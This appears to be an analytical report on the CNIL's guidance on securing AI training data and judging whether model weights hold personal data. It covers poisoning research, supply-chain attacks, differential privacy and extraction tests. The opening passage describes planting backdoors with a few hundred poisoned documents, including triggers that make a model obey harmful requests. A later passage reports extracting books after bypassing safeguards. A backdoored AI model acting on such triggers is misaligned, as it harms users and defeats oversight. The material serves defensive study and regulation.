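Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the dataset, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

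The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

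Producing gibberish does not expose anyone's personal data, and further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages. But the attack matters for the CNIL's advice on checking data, because random samples are good for finding careless annotation but nearly useless against a small, deliberate attack. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If all its documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, there would be roughly 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

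The CNIL also recommends checking where data comes from, verifying its integrity regularly and keeping a record of each version of the dataset. A developer can verify integrity by computing a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with a hash computed later. This detects tampering after collection but not a web page that an attacker poisoned before the developer scraped it, so the developer also has to judge the source.

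The CNIL refers developers to an article from its research laboratory, LINC, for further defences. Vallet (2022), in *AI System Security*, suggests limiting how much data comes from any single source. He also describes removing examples that reduce the model's accuracy. A well-made backdoor could survive this filtering, because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Vallet acknowledges that none of the methods he lists for protecting training data formally guarantees protection against all such attacks.

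Some contributors said that logging changes to datasets is technically demanding. The CNIL accepted that logging won't suit every project and reserved it for cases where changes are likely and could have serious consequences, such as when a developer fears poisoning.

### Hidden code and compromised libraries

Developers often download models that others have trained. Many of these come as pickle files, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add one that runs malicious code when someone opens the file. The CNIL recommends formats such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers with a description of how to arrange them. This keeps hidden code out of the file, but the weights themselves can still contain a backdoor.

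Software libraries carry a similar risk, as two attacks in 2026 showed. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TechInformed reported that an attacker compromised a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March. LiteLLM said the attack had probably started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases.

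One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor (2026) says the malicious versions stole login credentials from any system that installed them. Nolan (2026) reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. The samples the group published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the attackers had also obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote in early April. If the videos are genuine, they show that a breach at a data supplier can expose the people who produce training data as well as the people it describes.

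Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally made public in May. The company had removed the file containing the key but had not revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malicious version was available for about two hours. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period, according to the security company Wiz.

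The criminals in both attacks stole credentials through ordinary software and did not need to attack a model, which fits the CNIL's view of the most likely risks. The attacks also complicate the CNIL's advice to keep libraries up to date, because the malicious versions were new releases. Companies that installed updates automatically were therefore more exposed than those that checked them first.

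Contributors had suggested a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a system and its version, and the CNIL called the idea relevant. Such a list would have helped companies find out quickly whether either attack affected them, though it would not have stopped the attacks. The CNIL also welcomed a suggestion that developers plan how to respond to an incident and return to an earlier version.

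### Limiting the damage

Other measures limit what intruders can obtain if they get in. The CNIL recommends encrypting backups and communications, and giving each user only the access they need. If a dataset contains a lot of sensitive data, such as health records, the developer should store it separately, with its own encryption and user accounts, so that one stolen password does not give access to all the data. One contributor warned that separating sensitive data also shows an intruder where to find it. The CNIL agreed that developers should weigh this risk against the benefits.

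Access logs help a developer notice an intrusion and work out what someone copied, if a person or a program examines them. The CNIL recommends such logging even for data from public sources, because the labels may need protection when the original data does not.

The CNIL also suggests removing details from the data or adding random noise, and mentions differential privacy as an example. This technique limits how much any single record can affect a result. A training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

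P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. To achieve this, a developer can limit how far each record shifts the weights in a training step and then add noise to the update. An attacker who steals the finished model can then learn little about any one record.

The protection weakens if the same information appears in many records. If Morel's number appears on twenty pages, the bound for all twenty is e^(20 × 0.1), or about 7.4. More noise would lower the bound but usually make the model less accurate. Differential privacy applied only during training does not protect the original files, which still need encryption and access controls.

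Finally, the CNIL recommends security audits in which the developer's own staff or outside experts try the most common attacks. The audits can reveal weaknesses that a review of the documentation would miss, such as a key that still works months after someone published it.

### How much of the list a developer must follow

Several contributors said the security measures were too demanding for organisations with limited means. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership supported the practical examples but wanted the list to remain indicative, so that developers could reach the same goals in other ways. The CNIL says in the sheet that the list is indicative and that each controller must choose the measures its own risks require. A small company therefore need not adopt every listed measure, but it still has to meet Article 32 and may need measures that are not on the list.

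The CNIL was less accommodating about the need for security in general, saying that professionals in the field seem to have little training in ordinary risk management, while methods specific to AI are still at the research stage. It promised to clarify that the recommendations also cover fine-tuning, which more organisations do than training a model from scratch. It declined to recommend homomorphic encryption for general use. This technique allows computation on data that remains encrypted, but the CNIL considers it impractical in many cases.

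The CNIL and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership also disagreed about who should be responsible for stopping a system. The CNIL requires a way to stop systems that make certain automated decisions with serious consequences for people. The Centre objected that a model's developer often does not know whether a customer will use it for such decisions. The CNIL replied that the provider will usually have to build the stop function, because no one else can, and that the deployer decides when to use it. A provider that can't predict its customers' uses would be safest including the function from the start.

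## Personal data memorised in model weights: July 2025 to December 2026

On 22 July 2025, the CNIL published its method for determining whether a model contains personal data, along with the sheets on annotation and security. The EDPB had already rejected the idea that trained models are always anonymous, but some companies and a German regulator still defended it.

### Whether weights are personal data

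Hamburg's data protection authority made the best-known case for that position in its *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). A language model learns numerical relationships between tokens, which are often only fragments of words. The authority argued that these do not refer to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number can. On this view, a model that outputs someone's phone number has generated it rather than looked it up. People would therefore have rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the resulting model.

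Some respondents to the CNIL's questionnaire on AI models agreed. Of the 27 responses, 17 came from companies and 4 from professional bodies. Most of the people who filled it in had legal jobs, and none had a technical role in information security. One respondent argued that holding a model is not the same as storing personal data because nothing links its parameters to individuals, nobody can be sure that extracted data is true, and reconstructing the data takes work. Others said that published attacks succeed only under special conditions, such as when the attacker already has some of the training data.

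Several respondents took the opposite view, that the GDPR should apply whenever someone can extract personal data from a model. One wanted it to apply unless the developer could show that there was no risk. The CNIL does not say in its summary whether these responses came from the two civil society groups or the academics who took part. *Algorithms that Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) had made a similar legal argument, that a model vulnerable to certain attacks could itself count as personal data, much like a file in which codes replace people's names.

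Hamburg's argument about fragments would also apply to a compressed file. No single byte of a ZIP archive refers to Claire Morel, but the archive contains her phone number because a program can recover it. Decompression always works, however, whereas a model may reproduce a given text reliably, occasionally or never. This is a reason to test each model rather than apply one rule to all of them. Doubt about whether extracted data is true is a weaker objection, since an attacker can check a phone number by calling it, and the GDPR covers inaccurate data anyway.

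Copyright courts have also disagreed about what weights contain. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy", because they did not store the photographs. The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and the London judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. Neither court applied data protection law, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's, since both bodies infer what weights contain from what people can extract from them.

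### Warning signs, then attacks

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) is the English text of the July 2025 sheet. It requires an analysis for every model trained on personal data. The developer starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorised some of it:

- the data identifies people precisely, for example by name, face, voice or exact date of birth;
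- some records are rare or duplicated;
- the model has many parameters relative to the amount of training data;
- the model is overfitted, meaning that it follows its training examples too closely and does noticeably better on them than on new data.

Other signs include fine-tuning on personal data, training without privacy guarantees, a model designed to generate content, and published attacks on similar models. A single sign can make testing necessary. The absence of all of them does not prove that the model is anonymous.

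Respondents had complained that, without thresholds, such a list would require a thorough analysis of nearly every model, because some overfitting always occurs and most datasets contain unusual records. The CNIL kept these signs and set no thresholds. The respondents' prediction was correct for large language models. In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation trains such a model on public web datasets without changing their content, and the CNIL concludes that the organisation must run attack tests.

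The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks, which for a generative model are prompts designed to make it regurgitate training data. Harder attacks include model inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs a training example from the model's responses. With a face-recognition model, for instance, the attacker can start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a particular person. The result may be a blurred but recognisable face.

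As in the EDPB's test, the developer must consider every attack that anyone, including people who should not have access to the model, is reasonably likely to use. The documentation should describe the protective measures and, in most cases, the results of the attacks.

The CNIL illustrates the procedure with a hospital that wants a language model to help write consultation reports. The hospital first trains the model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes or other substitutes have replaced the patients' identities. In testing, simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the medical reports. The hospital now knows that the model is not anonymous. It can either stop testing and assume that the medical data is just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out how exposed the patients are. Further testing takes more resources,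 but it may justify lighter safeguards if the medical data proves hard to extract. In its checklist for developers, *Liste de vérification* (2025), the CNIL likewise asks for a separate estimate for each type of data where possible.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training dataset, so the attacker must already have the record or something close to it. In another of the CNIL's examples, a developer trains a neural network to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few households in the training data own a particular appliance, the model may be much more confident about them than about other households with the same appliance.

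In an invented example, the appliance is a pottery kiln. The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "kiln" for a household in the training data and 0.71 for a similar household outside it. The higher score suggests membership in the training data but does not prove it, because the second household's kiln may be harder to recognise.

Attackers can therefore train their own models, called shadow models, some with a given household's data and some without. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try its testing software, explains that the attacker then compares the target model's behaviour with that of the two groups. Suppose that 90% of the models trained with a household's data give that household a score above 0.95, compared with 5% of the models trained without its data. An attacker who applies this threshold to 1,000 households, 100 of which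 were in the training data, will on average flag 90 households correctly and 45 wrongly, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in the training data, the attacker will flag about 9 correctly and 50 wrongly, so most of the flags are wrong.

Disclosing that a household took part in an energy survey may do little harm, but disclosing that someone's record was in a register of psychiatric patients reveals something about their health. In Morel's case, this attack could show that the newspaper article was in the training dataset, but it would not give her number to anyone who did not already have it.

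### What researchers have measured

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the data, the model and the attack. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) contains some of the more reassuring ones. Google gave its Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether they continued with the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. The models reproduced the text much less often than earlier models, and Google's detection software found no personal information in the memorised passages. However, the test looks for long passages, so a model that gave Morel's number in a sentence of its own would pass.

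Membership inference against large models also tends to be weak on average. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues used many comparison models to attack language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, their attacks had an AUC below 0.7. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random one from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5.

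*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, reports less comforting results from commercial systems tested with their safeguards in place. The researchers recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass them. They recovered about 4% from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a famous novel appears online far more often than a physiotherapist's number. The study is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about how likely a model is to memorise an ordinary person's data.

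Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that adding some people's personal details to the training data could make a model memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's. Removing details could also make the model memorise others that it had not memorised before. A company that retrains its model without Morel's article therefore cannot assume that its earlier test results still hold for everyone else.

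These findings make it difficult to show that the likelihood of extraction is "insignificant" for every person, as the EDPB requires. Suppose a developer tests *n* randomly chosen people and extracts nobody's data. If the true share of exposed people is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, up to 0.03% of people may still be exposed. If the dataset mentions 10 million people, that is 3,000 of them, and the calculation covers only the attack that the developer tried. Testing the rarest and most duplicated records first would be more informative than random sampling alone.

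When the CNIL asked in its questionnaire whether it could set a numerical threshold, five respondents said no and four said yes. The supporters suggested a maximum success rate for attacks or a threshold based on differential privacy.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the developer tries. Google used it to train VaultGemma (2025), a model with a billion parameters, with ε of at most 2, and detected no memorisation in its tests. But Google said the model was about as useful as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The guarantee also applied only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to everything the training data contained about a person.

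### A system outside the GDPR with a model inside it

According to the CNIL, the use of an AI system may fall outside the GDPR even if the model in it does not, provided the system makes the likelihood of extracting personal data insignificant. Users must be unable to reach or copy the model by any means reasonably likely to be used. The provider can also restrict access, alter outputs and monitor for attacks. It must always test the whole system with attacks, and the CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the result.

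The claim is most plausible for a narrow system. Suppose an insurer's model has memorised details of past insurance claims, but the system built on it only sorts new claims into five categories and shows staff the category. Staff cannot make it print an old settlement. Membership inference may still be possible, but it is harder without confidence scores.

A public chatbot is a much weaker candidate. Its users can type anything, and many want information about real people. The Harry Potter results also show that safeguards on commercial systems can fail.

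Even if the claim succeeds, the GDPR still applies to personal data that users enter or that the system retrieves from elsewhere. It also applies to a company that supplies a non-anonymous model, even if the customer plans to build such a system around it. Morel would therefore lose her claim against the company using the system, but not against the model's supplier. To use her rights, she would have to find out who the supplier was, and the GDPR may not require the company using the system to tell her.

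### Personal data for one company but not for another

The Court of Justice gave some support to this kind of distinction in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, after replacing their names with codes and keeping the key. The Court held that whether such data is personal data for an organisation that holds it depends on whether that organisation can reasonably identify the people. But the Board could identify them, and its duty to inform them had to be judged from its own position.

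By the same reasoning, the hospital's model might contain personal data for the hospital but not for an outside company, because the hospital may be able to trace an extracted report to a patient when the company cannot. This would not help a company whose model reproduces Morel's name and number, which identify her to anyone. It also would not help if a patient's history were unusual enough to identify them without the key.

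The European Commission proposed going further in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB's test for models also considers whether other people could identify someone, so the change would make it easier for some companies to treat a model as anonymous. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the new definition, saying it went beyond the Court's case law and would weaken protection.

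Under another part of the proposal, a developer would have to remove sensitive data left in a dataset or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would give output filters for sensitive data an explicit basis in the regulation, which the CNIL's recommendations cannot do.

### When a supposedly anonymous model leaks

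A developer may conclude in good faith that its model is anonymous and later learn that someone has extracted personal data from it. The CNIL recommends that developers regularly check their analysis of the model's anonymity as attacks improve, and give users a way to report incidents.

After an extraction, the developer should stop further exploitation of the weakness and try to find out who has already used it. It must also decide whether a personal data breach has occurred. If so, it must document the breach and, if people are likely to be at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected. Informing them could be difficult for a developer that has deleted its training dataset.

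The CNIL says a developer may avoid liability for a breach if it had done a sufficient, documented analysis, an unforeseeable technical advance made the extraction possible, and it then responded properly. This gives developers a reason to test carefully, but it also means that Morel's number could leak without anyone having broken the rules.

In serious cases, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it. Withdrawal works if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not if other people have already downloaded the weights.

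### PANAME, Genmod and the missing sheet

The CNIL is developing tools to test and trace models. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for privacy tests. The CNIL's partners are France's cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), a government centre for digital regulation (PEReN) and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The project aims to make tests from the research literature cheaper and more consistent, since much of the existing code was written for experiments and needs a lot of work before companies can use it.

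In early 2026 the partners invited organisations in the EU to try the library on their own models, without payment. The CNIL scheduled a workshop for 13 April and publication for autumn 2026. On the application form, testers state whether they can supply shadow models and, if not, whether computing resources are the main obstacle. They probably will be for large language models, because training even one comparison model is expensive. Once the library is public, developers may optimise their models for its particular tests, a risk that respondents to the questionnaire had raised.

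The CNIL first released Genmod, a tool for tracing how models with publicly downloadable weights are related, in late 2025. Users can look up a model to see which models it was made from and which have been made from it. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte* describes four ways of making a new model: fine-tuning an existing model, storing its weights with less precision, adding a small adapter, or merging several models. Data memorised by the original model may remain after any of these changes.

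If Morel found her number in one open model, Genmod could therefore show which others to check. It would not show whether those models had memorised the number. It can also miss private copies, because it relies on public information from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The CNIL's notice of 26 August, *AI* (2026), announced faster searches, an English version and weekly updates for Genmod.

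The CNIL has yet to explain who must act on Genmod's results. In its July 2025 sheet, it promised another on the obligations for non-anonymous models. BABL AI's *CNIL Finalizes New AI Recommendations* reported that a public consultation was planned for late 2025, and Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reported that the subject was also in the CNIL's 2026 work programme. But the CNIL's English-language list of AI publications shows neither the promised sheet nor a release of the PANAME library between late May and 3 December 2026.

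Respondents to the questionnaire had suggested several ways to divide the work. Deployers could forward requests to the model's provider, and the provider could send back corrected versions. A company that fine-tunes a model could answer for the data it added. For open models, one respondent proposed banning publication by default if the model has memorised personal data, while another wanted the provider to stay in contact with users and tell them the outcome of requests. Until the CNIL chooses among these approaches, Morel may be able to trace her number through a family of models without knowing which company has to remove it.
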